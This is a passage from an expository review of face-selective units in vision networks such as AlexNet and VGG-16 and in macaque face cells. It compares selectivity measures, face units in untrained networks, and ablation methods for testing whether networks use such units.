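Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels are special compared with mixtures of channels, which Szegedy and colleagues had doubted. They replaced the 256 channels of the fifth layer with 256 random weighted sums of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo. The number of different concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that training had aligned many concepts with single channels, at least in this AlexNet. Batch normalisation, which is now common in vision networks, considerably reduced the number of such concepts without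 reducing accuracy.

People found far more meaning in the channels here than in the study of synthetic images by Gale and colleagues, but the two percentages, 76% and 4%, measure quite different things. The 76% is the share of channels in the fifth layer of the AlexNet trained on places, 194 of 256, for which raters agreed with an earlier human description. These raters looked at highlighted patches of real photographs and judged a suggested phrase, which could name a part or a texture. Gale's volunteers looked for whole objects in generated images without a suggested phrase, and the network they studied was trained on different categories.

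### The case against "object detector"

Gale and colleagues applied several of these measures to the same units. They recorded 233 channels in AlexNet's fifth layer, 2,738 units in the sixth and 2,239 in the seventh, using 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. For each unit and measure, they found the category with the highest score. The table shows some extreme cases, with precision calculated among the top 100 images.

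| Layer and unit | CCMAS | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 7, unit 255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Layer 7, unit 31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Layer 6, unit 582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Layer 5, channel 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Layer 5, channel 78 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

In the seventh layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. A unit could also have a high CCMAS for more than one category. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among its top images was orangutans, which made up 14% of them.

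None of the units was localist. The best hit rate at perfect precision was 8%, for unit 255 in the seventh layer, another Monarch butterfly unit. At least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs did. Since a single odd photograph could have caused the low rate, Gale and colleagues also measured hit rates at 95% precision, and the rates were similarly low.

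They then tested channels that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors in two larger networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, using 100,000 images that included 300 photographs of buses. Gale and colleagues report that the channels with the highest IoU in three trained networks had precisions of 0, 0.27 and 0.53 among their top 100 images. None reached the 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues had used. The first channel had no buses among its top 100 images, even though its average activation was 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for other images.

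Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They accept that this depends partly on how "object detector" is defined. They suggest that one reasonable standard would be a threshold at which a unit produces more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. In any case, they think a hit rate of 8% at perfect precision is too low for a unit to be called an object detector.

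We can't tell from their results how selective channel 151 is, because they used only ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A channel that fired on every face and nothing else would have scored badly, since its top images would have come from many categories, such as hats, instruments and sports equipment, and its precision for each one would have been low. A fair test would need new labels for whether each photograph contains a face.

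### How a partly selective unit can still be informative

A unit may be a poor detector by these standards and still carry a lot of information. The best Monarch unit, measured by hit rate minus false alarm rate, scored 0.91. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not Monarchs, which is slightly too high for that score. A score of 0.91 allows a false alarm rate of at most 9%, or about 65,000 images. At that rate, all 1,241 Monarchs would also be above the threshold, and about 98% of the images above it would not be Monarchs.

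The same score means that the unit fires on at least 91% of the Monarchs and on at most 9% of everything else. When it fires, the odds that the picture shows a Monarch rise at least tenfold. On equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, it would easily meet the standard of more hits than either misses or false alarms. It fails in the full set because Monarchs are so rare there that even a unit that fired on every one would need a false alarm rate below 0.17% to meet the standard.

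The bus channel with a precision of 0.53 was also useful. Only 0.3% of the test images showed buses, so its top 100 images included over 170 times as many bus images as a random sample of 100 would.

A later layer can also combine several partial signals. For example, a second unit could give 10 for the six faces that unit A from the example above missed, 0 for the other four faces, and 5 for nine non-faces, different from the nine that activate A. The sum of the two units' activations is 10 for every face and at most 5 for every other image, so a threshold of 7 separates them perfectly. A third unit could therefore become a face detector by adding the two activations, even though neither of the first two units would count as one.

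Gale and colleagues would probably accept most of this. They describe the Monarch unit as responding to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories, and they object to naming the unit after the butterfly. Their objection holds for someone who wants to read a face signal from a single unit, because that person sees only the unit's activation and not the sum.

### Do measures of face selectivity agree?

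Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared measures on faces directly. They used a VGG-16 network trained both to recognise faces and to categorise objects, and showed it a set of pictures that neuroscientists use to find face-selective areas in the brain. They compared four measures in five convolutional layers:

- The face selectivity index, which is usually defined by the same formula as CCMAS, with a cut-off of 0.3. This requires a response to faces about twice as strong as to other images.
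- d′ (d-prime), the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the activations, with a cut-off of 0.65.
- A Wilcoxon test, which compares the ranks of the activations and so limits the influence of a few extreme values.
- A series of t-tests, in which faces had to beat each of the other categories separately.

The index classified up to 20% of single units as face-selective, while each of the other measures classified at most 3%. One likely reason is that the index doesn't account for how much the activations vary. A unit that fires on one face and nothing else gets the maximum index, but a single response is weak evidence in a statistical test.

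For whole channels, the measures ranked differently, and d′ selected the most, up to 35%. Lado and Dobs also found fewer face-selective channels when they reduced each map to its average than when they used its maximum or the square root of its summed squares. A statement that "a third of the channels are face-selective" therefore means little without the measure, the cut-off and the method of summarising the map.

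A network can have more selective units than another even though those units are less selective. *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks* (2025) compared CLIP, which was trained on images and text, with ResNet, which was trained on images alone. CLIP had a higher proportion of category-selective neurons, but they were less specific.

Lado and Dobs ranked the channels of the last convolutional layer by each measure and compared the rankings with the damage from switching channels off. The ranking by face selectivity index matched the damage best, but the correlation was only −0.29. The sign is presumably negative because rank 1 marked the most important channel. For each measure, they also trained a simple classifier to distinguish 100 people using the activations of 96 channels chosen by that measure. Accuracy was about the same for all four measures. This could be because the chosen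 sets of channels are equally useful, or because most sets of 96 channels contain enough information about identity. A comparison with randomly chosen channels would help distinguish these explanations.

From the seventh convolutional layer onwards, the measures' rankings of single units agreed more in a trained network than in one with random weights, and agreement increased with depth only in the trained network. Whether a unit counts as face-selective therefore depends even more on the choice of measure in an untrained network.

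## Face-preferring units in untrained networks and in the macaque brain

A network can contain face-selective units before any training, while its weights are still random. Baek, Song and colleagues looked for such units in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) because neuroscientists disagree about whether face-selective cells in the brain depend on experience. Monkeys raised without seeing faces don't develop normal face-selective areas, but infant monkeys already have some cells that prefer faces. With a computer model, researchers can test a network that has had no experience at all.

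### 250 face units among 43,264

Baek and colleagues drew every weight in AlexNet's five convolutional layers at random from a bell curve centred on zero. They concentrated on the fifth layer, which has 43,264 units (256 channels of 13 × 13 positions). They counted each position as a separate unit because units in the same channel had different preferences.

Baek and colleagues used greyscale test pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, with 260 of each. They matched the categories for brightness, contrast, size and position, and laid each object over a meaningless textured background. They also checked that the faces resembled each other about as much as the pictures in the other categories did. These controls address the main weakness of the YouTube experiment by Le and colleagues, in which the faces and distractors came from different collections.

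A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to 200 faces than to 200 pictures from each of the other categories (P < 0.001, rank-sum test). Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units per network (standard deviation 63), or 0.58% of the layer, met this criterion.

Chance in the choice of pictures can't explain this number. A unit whose responses were unrelated to category would meet the criterion for faces in one such comparison about once in 2,000 times. That would give about 22 units in the layer, and fewer would meet it in all five comparisons. But a unit can meet the criterion with a weak preference. With 200 pictures per category, an ROC area of about 0.6 is enough, so a unit may qualify even if it responds more to the non-face picture in four out of ten pairs of a face and a non-face.

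For the strength of the preference, Baek and colleagues used a face selectivity index:

FSI = (mean for faces − mean for others) / √((σ²(faces) + σ²(others)) / 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the unit's responses. With averages of 3 and 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, the index is 0.5. (Lado and Dobs call this measure d′ and use the name "face selectivity index" for a different formula.) The typical value for the random units was not significantly different from that of 158 monkey cells (P = 0.08), but the whole distributions differed significantly in a second test (P = 0.0002).

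Both the number of face units and their selectivity grew with depth. Face units made up 0.008% of units in the first layer, 0.047% in the second, 0.49% in the third, 0.53% in the fourth and 0.58% in the fifth.

### How random weights can produce a preference

The invented unit with an eye strip and a cheek strip shows how this can happen. The eye and cheek strips have brightness 0.3 and 0.7 for the face, 0.5 and 0.5 for the blank wall, and 0.1 and 0.9 for the dark shelf above a white wall. With weights w₁ and w₂, the weighted sum is higher for the face than for the blank wall by 0.2(w₂ − w₁). If the weights are random, this difference is positive for half of all such units, so half prefer the face to the blank wall. But the sum for the face exceeds the sum for the shelf by 0.2(w₁ − w₂), which always has the opposite sign, so no weights can make a single unit prefer the face to both.

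A second layer can produce a unit that responds most to the face. Suppose the first layer has two units, each with weights −2 and +2, and their biases are −0.5 and −1. The first unit gives 0.3 for the face, 0 for the blank wall and 1.1 for the shelf. The second gives 0, 0 and 0.6. A unit in the next layer that adds the first activation and subtracts twice the second gives 0.3 for the face and 0 for the other two. If its two weights are instead drawn at random from the same bell curve centered on zero, about one pair in ten will give the face the highest activation.

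Real faces vary, and there are far more kinds of non-face than walls and shelves, so a much smaller share of units is face-preferring than in the example. But a layer with 43,264 units can still contain some. The example also fits the near-absence of face units in AlexNet's first two layers, and Baek and colleagues conclude that the effect needs several rounds of weighted sums and curves. The number of face units stayed about the same when they varied the spread of the weights from 5% to 200% of its usual value.

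This mechanism is not specific to faces. Among the units that Baek and colleagues analysed in most detail, 465 were selective for faces, 772 for horns and 7 for hands. When they tested random networks on ImageNet, 39 of the 1,000 categories had selective units, including gazanias (daisy-like flowers). Categories tended to have more selective units if their pictures produced fifth-layer activations that were similar to each other and clearly different from those of other categories (correlation 0.59). Faces share a simple arrangement, so a random weighted sum has a better chance of separating them from other images.

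The random units seem to respond to the arrangement of facial features more than to skin texture or single eyes. They responded less to scrambled faces than to intact ones, as expected, because scrambled faces were among the pictures used to select them. A better test used "texform" faces, which keep the local texture of a face but destroy its layout. The units responded no more to these than to ordinary objects.

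### A classifier on top of the face units

Baek and colleagues then tested whether the face units carry enough information to detect faces. They used a support vector machine, a program that finds the weighted sum and threshold that best separate two labelled groups. They fitted it to the units' activations for 40 faces and 40 other pictures, none of which they had used to select the units, and tested it on further pictures.

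The classifier did better with a single face unit than with shuffled responses, but a single unselective unit gave no such improvement. With 465 face units, it did about as well as with all 43,264 units in the layer. It also did about equally well with units selective for the other categories and no face units, so face units were sufficient for the task but not necessary. Baek and colleagues attribute the success without face units to the small number of categories, because a picture that looks like none of the alternatives is probably a face.

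The random network didn't detect faces on its own either. It relied on a classifier trained with labels on an easy set of pictures, half of which were faces.

### Comparing a network with its own starting point

A unit may prefer faces even before training, so crediting training with the preference requires testing the same network beforehand. Le and colleagues reported such a test, and training accounted for nearly all of their best unit's advantage over always answering "no face".

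Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on three sets of photographs: 500 ImageNet categories without recognisable faces, the full ImageNet, and ImageNet with an added category of faces. Compared with untrained networks, average face selectivity was lower after training on the set without faces and higher after training on the set with the added face category. A classifier using the face units also performed worse in the first case and better in the second.

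Networks trained with the face category had more face units than networks trained without faces, but fewer than untrained networks. Baek and colleagues suggest that training sharpens the strongly selective units and removes the weak ones. If so, counting units alone would show the loss but not the sharpening. Some of the gain from training with faces may be due to familiarity, since the added category consisted of face pictures from the study itself.

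Training on the full ImageNet also lowered the average selectivity, even though its photographs include many faces. This is consistent with the face channel that Yosinski and colleagues found, because the average over thousands of units can fall while a few become very selective.

The baseline should include several random initializations. With a standard deviation of 63 face units, two untrained networks will often differ by about 90, so a gap of that size between one trained and one untrained network could be due to chance.

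Testing units on images that weren't used to select them guards against double dipping, which slightly inflated the accuracy of the YouTube face unit. Baek and colleagues tested their units on 50 unused faces from the original set and on three other sets, one of them computer-generated. The units still responded more to faces than to other pictures. The unused faces from the original set give the cleanest test, because they share its controls for brightness and background. Because these networks were random, passing the test shows only that a preference is real. Showing that a preference came from training requires a comparison with the untrained network.

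### Face cells in macaques

The best-studied face-selective units are cells in the brains of macaque monkeys. Charles Gross discovered them in the temporal lobe, and later brain imaging showed that many lie together in "face patches" a few millimetres across. *Cortical face processing systems* (Yovel, Duchaine and Freiwald, 2024) reports that typically 90% or more of the visually responsive cells in a patch are face-selective, depending on the criterion. It also reports that half the cells in two of the middle patches are sensitive to contrasts between parts of the face, such as the nose and the left eye. Viola and Jones's detector relied on this kind of contrast first.

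These cells prefer faces, but the preference can be interpreted in two ways. The cells may signal the category "face", whatever the particular face looks like. Or they may respond to visual features that are common in faces, in which case other objects with those features should also activate them. Harvard's *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces* illustrates the difference with an imaginary "tennis neuron". If it signalled the category "tennis", it would fire for a racket and a ball but not for a lemon, even though the lemon looks more like the ball than the racket does.

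Ordinary photographs can hardly show whether face cells respond to faces as a category or to the visual features of faces, because faces nearly always have those features. Face cells respond somewhat to clocks and round fruit, but their stronger response to faces still fits the category reading. A stronger test would use pictures that don't look like faces but drive the cells as much as faces do.

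### Pictures evolved to drive face cells

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, produced such pictures with a program called XDream. It starts from noise images, shows them to a monkey and records how strongly a cell fires for each. It then recombines and slightly alters the images that made the cell fire most to produce the next set. A generative network draws the pictures and isn't limited to realistic objects.

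One cell fired 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces, 18 above it for monkey faces, and slightly below it for objects. It reached 64 above background for the last generation of evolved images. Across the face cells, evolved images were about as effective as photographs of faces.

Bardon and colleagues then showed people 39 images evolved for face cells and 47 evolved for cells that did not prefer faces. To control for the generator's blurry style, they had it redraw real face photographs. The table gives results from three of their six experiments. In one, people had to click on the mouth, and the last column measures how widely the clicks scattered (0 means everyone clicked in the same place).

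| Images | "There is a face" | Face-likeness, 1 to 5 | Scatter of clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Evolved for other cells | 11% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Photographs of non-face objects | 5% | 1.2 | 2.6 |

People recognised most of the redrawn faces, so the generator's style can't be the main reason they saw so few faces in the evolved images. When asked for a single word, they described the images evolved for face cells as "monkey" 14% of the time and as "face" 4% of the time. These images had a small but statistically significant lead over images evolved for other cells, which suggests that they did contain something face-like.

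The cells' responses to ordinary pictures fit the same account. For these pictures, a face cell's firing rate had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's ratings of how face-like they were. The evolved images produced very high firing rates but received low ratings. A cell that signalled the category could not respond this way unless monkeys see faces in these images where people don't. Bardon and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, since they compared monkey cells with human ratings. They also leave open whether a population of cells signals the category even though its individual cells respond to features.

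### Predicting a face preference from pictures of objects

If a cell responds to visual features, its responses to objects should reveal which ones, and we could use those features to predict how much it prefers faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues tested this in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* (2023) by recording how cells in and around the face patches responded to hundreds of objects.

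Suppose a cell's responses to objects fit the formula 2 × roundness + 3 × dark spots. If the average object scores 0.4 on roundness and 0.2 on dark spots, the predicted response is 1.4. If the average face scores 0.8 and 0.9, the predicted response is 4.3, a strong preference for faces, even though the formula was fitted only to objects. Another cell, with weights of −1 and 1, would respond at −0.2 to the average object and 0.1 to the average face, relative to its background rate, so its preference for faces should be much weaker. Researchers can then compare these predictions with the cells' real responses to faces.

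Vinken and colleagues found that a cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how face-selective it was. Colour and simple shape properties like those in the example were not enough to make this prediction, but it worked with the features of deep networks trained on objects in general. They conclude that the cells share a general code for objects, and that face cells are those whose preferred direction in that code happens to point towards faces. If a cell only signalled "face", there would be no reason to expect its weak responses to chairs and fruit to predict its face selectivity.

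ImageNet contains some faces, so a network trained on it may have learned features that suit them. The evidence would be stronger if the network had never processed a face. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) comes close to this. It describes networks trained on human brain scans to predict activity in the fusiform face area, a face-selective region, using only photographs without people. The networks still responded selectively to faces, even when the training photographs contained no animals either, although they matched the brain less well than before.

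Researchers have also tested responses to objects that accidentally look like faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) reports that macaque face cells responded to such objects mostly because of individual parts, such as the dark holes in a leather belt, even when the parts weren't arranged like a face. A model fitted only to pictures without real or illusory faces could account for the cells' preference. In people, *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (2025) found that only 162 of 753 recording sites selective for human faces were also selective for face-like objects. That result fits either reading, because a face-like object isn't a face and also lacks most of a face's features.

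### Hidden faces and a code that switches

The reverse test hides the features of a face. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020) reports that cells in a middle face patch of two monkeys responded to the part of a picture where a face should be, even when an object covered it. The response was weaker than for a visible face but stronger than for other parts of the picture. This counts against the view that the cells need to see eyes or a mouth. It doesn't establish the category reading, though, because the cells could be responding to the sight of the body below the hidden face.

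In March 2026, Shi, Bi and colleagues published the most important reply to Vinken and colleagues, *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*. They showed three macaques more than a thousand faces and 1,392 objects. For each cell, they fitted one formula to its responses to objects and another to its responses to faces, using 60 features derived from AlexNet. If face cells use one general code, the weights in the two formulas should agree. Over the whole response, the weights were barely correlated (0.16 for the most important feature and −0.07 for the second).

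Shi and colleagues found the reason by dividing the response into windows of 20 milliseconds. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the two formulas agreed, and in both, face-like features raised the response. The formula for faces then changed within 20 milliseconds, while the formula for objects stayed the same throughout. In 62% of the cells in the middle patch, features that had raised the response to a face now lowered it, and the cells became sensitive to finer differences between faces.

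The result therefore partly supports both sides. The early response, which separates faces from objects, uses the general code that Vinken and colleagues described. The later response uses a code specific to faces, but that code serves to tell one face from another. With enough cells, Shi and colleagues could identify individual faces better from the later activity than from the earlier activity.

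The switch is the best candidate for a category signal, and it doesn't simply follow the firing rate. Headless animal bodies drove the cells more strongly than some faces did but did not trigger the switch, whereas some degraded faces triggered it despite weak responses. To detect the switch for a single picture, Shi and colleagues had to track how the ranking of responses changed across the whole population of cells. Even then the boundary was not sharp, because the switch was reliable for human and monkey faces, variable for dog faces and weaker for objects that look like faces.

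The same firing rate can thus mean different things at different times. In The Transmitter's *switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, says that strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell has one fixed response to its preferred stimuli, should be abandoned. Shi and colleagues attribute the switch to connections that loop back within the patch. A small recurrent model in which units inhibit their neighbours reproduced the reversal. AlexNet is a feedforward network without such loops, so its units can't change their code while processing an image.

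## Silencing face units in a network trained on faces and objects

Ablation, or silencing, tests whether a network uses a unit. Researchers can silence exactly the units they choose in an artificial network, whereas in a monkey they have to use drugs or electrical currents, which usually reach many cells at once.

### Face channels and object channels

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained a single VGG-16 network both to identify 1,714 people and to sort photographs into 423 ImageNet categories. They wanted to know whether the two tasks would end up using different channels, although the design reserved none for faces.

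Researchers silence one channel at a time and measure how much worse the network does on each task. They then rank the channels separately for faces and objects by how much silencing each one hurts performance. Suppose that silencing channel A raises the loss by 0.08 on faces and 0.01 on objects, silencing channel B raises it by 0.01 on faces and 0.06 on objects, and silencing channel C raises it by 0.05 on both. A and C then rank high for faces, and B and C rank high for objects.

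The face channels are the top 20% of the face ranking in the last convolutional layer, or about 102 of its 512 channels. The object channels are the top 20% of the object ranking. *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* (Miao and Dobs, 2025) reports the accuracy of the same network before and after silencing each group.

| Channels silenced | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
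| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face channels | Identifying people | 92.54% | 30.45% |
| Object channels | Categorising objects | 52.34% | 21.19% |

(The paper prints the drop for faces as 59.8 points, but the two accuracies differ by 62.09.)

These drops alone don't show that the channels are specialised. The ranking picked the channels whose silencing does the most damage, and a group of only channels like C would also have produced large drops. The evidence for specialisation is that the damage fell mainly on one task. Lado and Dobs, who used this network to compare measures of selectivity, describe the face channels as a distinct set whose loss selectively impairs the face task, so most of these channels must be more like A than like C.

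The other 410 channels still identified 30% of the photographs correctly, about 500 times the rate expected from guessing among 1,714 people. So the face channels carry much, but not all, of the information the network uses to tell people apart.

Because the face task was recognition, a channel could rank high without signalling that a face is present. High-ranking channels also did not have to be face-selective, because the ranking used only the damage caused by silencing each channel, and Lado and Dobs found only a weak link between that damage and face selectivity.

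### Retraining around the damage

To test whether the network could adjust to losing its face channels, Miao and Dobs then kept those channels at zero and trained the remaining weights further on both tasks. Face recognition recovered completely. It also recovered when they permanently silenced the face and object channels together, which removed up to 40% of the layer.

The original network relied on its face channels, but a network of this design doesn't need those particular channels to recognise faces. It is unclear how accuracy recovered after retraining. Other channels may have become face-selective, or they may already have carried enough information, so that only the later layers had to change. Miao and Dobs didn't look for new face-selective channels after retraining. Freezing everything up to the silenced layer and retraining only the layers after it would help answer this. If accuracy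 still recovered, the surviving channels must already have carried enough information.

In another version, they silenced the face channels only at the start of retraining and then let them change with the rest. The network came to depend on the original object channels about as much as before. It also came to depend on the face channels again, more after retraining on both tasks than after retraining on faces alone.

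### Choosing units with one set of pictures and testing them with another

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, started from selectivity and measured the damage afterwards. Their main network was an AlexNet that had learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give two altered copies of a photograph similar outputs and to give different photographs different ones. (The method they used, Barlow Twins, does this indirectly, by making the numbers in the output as independent of each other as possible.)

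A sound experiment of this kind has five steps:

1. Show the network pictures of faces and other things, and select the face units by a stated criterion.
2. Measure the intact network's accuracy on a different set of pictures, separately for each category.
3. Set the face units to zero and measure again on the same pictures.
4. Repeat step 3 with random groups of other units, equal in number, from the same layers and with similar average activity.
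5. Compare the damage category by category.

For step 1, Prince and colleagues used 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled pictures. To count as a face unit, a unit had to respond significantly more to faces than to each of the other groups, after correcting for the large number of tests. They selected body, scene and word units in the same way.

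They checked the selection on 400 colour pictures, and the units still preferred the same categories. In an untrained AlexNet, the preferences didn't carry over to the colour pictures. But Baek and colleagues found that face units in their random networks kept their preference on new images. The colour pictures differed from the greyscale ones in content as well as colour, which may have made this a harder test.

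Step 2 required a classifier because a network trained without labels doesn't output categories. Prince and colleagues froze the network and trained a classifier on top of it to distinguish the 1,000 ImageNet categories. On average, the correct category was among the classifier's top five predictions for 61.5% of the photographs. The researchers then silenced every face unit in all seven layers at once, without retraining the classifier.

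ImageNet has no "face" category. Silencing the face units reduced accuracy most in several dog breeds and in categories whose photographs often include people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle". To avoid biasing the estimate, Prince and colleagues used half of the test photographs to pick the ten categories with the largest losses and the other half to measure those losses. In the second half, accuracy in these categories fell by an average of 53.2 points. Silencing the scene units raised accuracy in the same categories by 2.4 points.

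They also compared each category's loss in accuracy with how strongly its photographs had driven the face units in the intact network. The correlation was −0.61, so categories that drove the units more tended to lose more accuracy. The average correlation across face, body, scene and word units was −0.57. The correlation for face units hardly changed when they selected units that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to each other category (again −0.61), or silenced only the top 1% of face units in each layer (−0.54).

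A correlation of −0.61 means that activation accounts for about 37% of the variation in damage between categories. Some correlation follows from the method, because silencing a face unit means setting its activation to zero. If the unit's activation on a photograph of a coral reef is already zero, silencing it changes nothing, so silencing can only harm categories that activate at least some of the units. The large drops in accuracy show that the network used the activations it lost, which the method did not guarantee.

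The dog results matter for whether to call these face units, because the units evidently contribute to recognising animals. Channel 151 similarly responded to a cat and to lions as well as people. The experiment shows that the network uses units that prefer faces, but not that it uses them as a signal for human faces.

### Random units of similar activity

Prince and colleagues compared the face units with random groups containing the same number of units from each layer. When they silenced the random groups, the damage hardly varied between categories, and its correlation with activation fell to nearly zero. But they didn't match the random groups to the face units for activity.

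If the face units in a layer have an average activation of 2.0 over all the test photographs and the other units average 0.5, silencing 1,000 face units removes four times as much total activation as silencing 1,000 random units. Silencing the face units could do more damage for that reason alone, whatever they respond to. A better control would pair each face unit with another unit from the same layer with about the same average activation.

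In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne and colleagues (2022) silenced groups of units in AlexNet, VGG-16 and two other networks. They compared the units that did the most damage when silenced with those that a linear probe would pick out, and found only a weak relationship. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations, like the one Baek and colleagues put on top of their face units. Selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage better than selectivity alone.

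The other selective groups partly make up for the missing control. Across the 1,000 categories, the losses from silencing face units and scene units had a correlation of −0.21, and the average correlation over all pairs of groups was 0.02. If activity alone explained the results, silencing any of these groups should have harmed much the same categories, because body, scene and word units also respond strongly to some photographs. Differences in activity can't easily explain why one group matters for dogs and another for places, though they could explain part of the size of the damage.

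### The dispute over selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, challenged the assumption that selective units matter more than others. They silenced units one at a time in three networks and compared the resulting rise in loss with each unit's selectivity for the category that activated it most. They measured selectivity with what Gale and colleagues call CCMAS.

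In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it was −0.428, so silencing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no correlation in the later ones. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, silencing selective channels was no more harmful than silencing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying networks by looking at their most selective units might be misleading.

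In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied that average accuracy doesn't show how much silencing a unit harms accuracy in particular categories. They studied an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Silencing a channel that responds to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms.

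Both results can be true because the two categories are a small part of the test set. Each category has 200 test photographs, so a loss of 23 points is 46 photographs and a loss of 15 points is 30. Together, these 76 photographs are about 0.1% of the 73,000 in the test set, so the bed channel would seem hardly to matter to someone who looked only at the average.

For more than half of the channels in the fifth layer, silencing that channel alone lowered the score of at least one category by over 10 points. Silencing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered the waterfall category's score by 50 points. These figures are somewhat too high because each is for the worst-affected of 365 categories, and that category was chosen and measured on the same photographs. Chance can hardly explain the drop for waterfalls, though, or why the categories that suffered most tended to match what the channel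 responded to.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also confirmed the original finding. Removing more selective channels did less harm to overall accuracy, but more harm to the category that suffered most. The two papers' results are mostly consistent, but their interpretations differ on whether a unit should count as important if it matters a great deal for bedrooms and youth hostels but very little for anything else. For someone who studies face units, the relevant measure is damage to faces. If removing a face unit lowered accuracy by 30 points in each of five categories out of 1,000, average accuracy would fall by only 0.15 points.

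In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training loss that penalised selective units, so the network had to solve its task with fewer of them. Moderately reducing selectivity lowered accuracy only a little and in some cases raised it, while training networks to be more selective made them perform worse. Silencing can't test whether a network could learn to do without selective units, because it removes a unit from a network that already uses it. But because the result is about networks trained differently, the bed channel may still be important in the network that has it, just as the recovery that Miao and Dobs observed doesn't rule out the original damage.

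None of these three papers is about faces. Morcos and colleagues also note that they measured selectivity for the categories the network had to name, and that selectivity for other features might behave differently. Faces are one such feature in an ImageNet network, because they help it recognize many categories but are not a category themselves.

### When silencing has no effect

If silencing a face unit doesn't change the network's output, the network may not use that unit, or other units may carry the same signal. Suppose two units each give 1 for a face and 0 for anything else, and a later unit reports a face when their sum exceeds 0.5. Silencing only one of them leaves the sum for a face at 1, so the network still makes no mistakes, and testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters. But if both are silenced, the network misses every face.

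If the later unit's threshold is 1.5 instead, silencing either unit makes the network miss every face. Each unit would then appear to be responsible for all of face detection. We therefore can't calculate the damage from silencing a group of units by adding up the damage from silencing each one alone.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a case of redundancy in the brains of mice. Cells on both sides of a motor area are active while a mouse prepares a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. This showed that either side could maintain the plan and help restore the other.

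Dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step, encourages redundancy because the network can't depend on any one unit. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained this way lost little accuracy until the share of silenced units reached about the share that dropout had switched off during training. Networks that had learned real patterns also lost less accuracy under silencing than networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels. In a well-trained face network, most units can therefore probably be silenced one at a time with little loss of accuracy, including many that carry a good face signal.

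Silencing units in growing groups can expose redundancy. In the network for places, Zhou, Sun and colleagues identified the channels whose removal hurt a given category most and silenced them one after another. Performance on that category fell by an average of 28 points after the first five and by more than 40 after the first ten, while removing ten random channels had almost no effect. The channels were chosen for the damage they caused, so a comparison with other categories, as in the network trained on faces and objects, would be needed to show whether the damage was specific.

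### When silencing does too much damage

Silencing can also make a unit look important when it carries no information. Suppose that unit u gives 1 for a face and 0 for anything else, while unit c gives 5 for every image. A later unit computes

z = u + c − 5

and reports a face if z is greater than 0.5. The constant −5 is a bias that training has adjusted to cancel c. If someone sets c to zero, z is −4 for a face and −5 for everything else, so the network never reports a face again. Yet c has never distinguished one image from another.

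Setting a unit to its average activation avoids this mistake. The table gives the accuracy on equal numbers of faces and other images.

| Unit silenced | Set to zero | Set to its average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u (responds only to faces) | 50% | 50% |
| c (the same for every image) | 50% | 100% |

Only the second column separates the two units. But setting a unit to its average isn't always safer than setting it to zero. A unit that gives 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest has an average of 1, a value it never gives for a real image. Later layers weren't trained on that value, but they were often trained on zero. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their averages did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks than setting them to zero.

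A third method, activation patching, replaces the unit's activation with its activation on a different image. The unit really produces this value, but the combination with the other units' activations may still be new to the later layers. According to Hu and colleagues, the results can depend on how one chooses the replacement and measures the effect. If a face unit matters under all three methods, its importance is much less likely to come from the silencing method.

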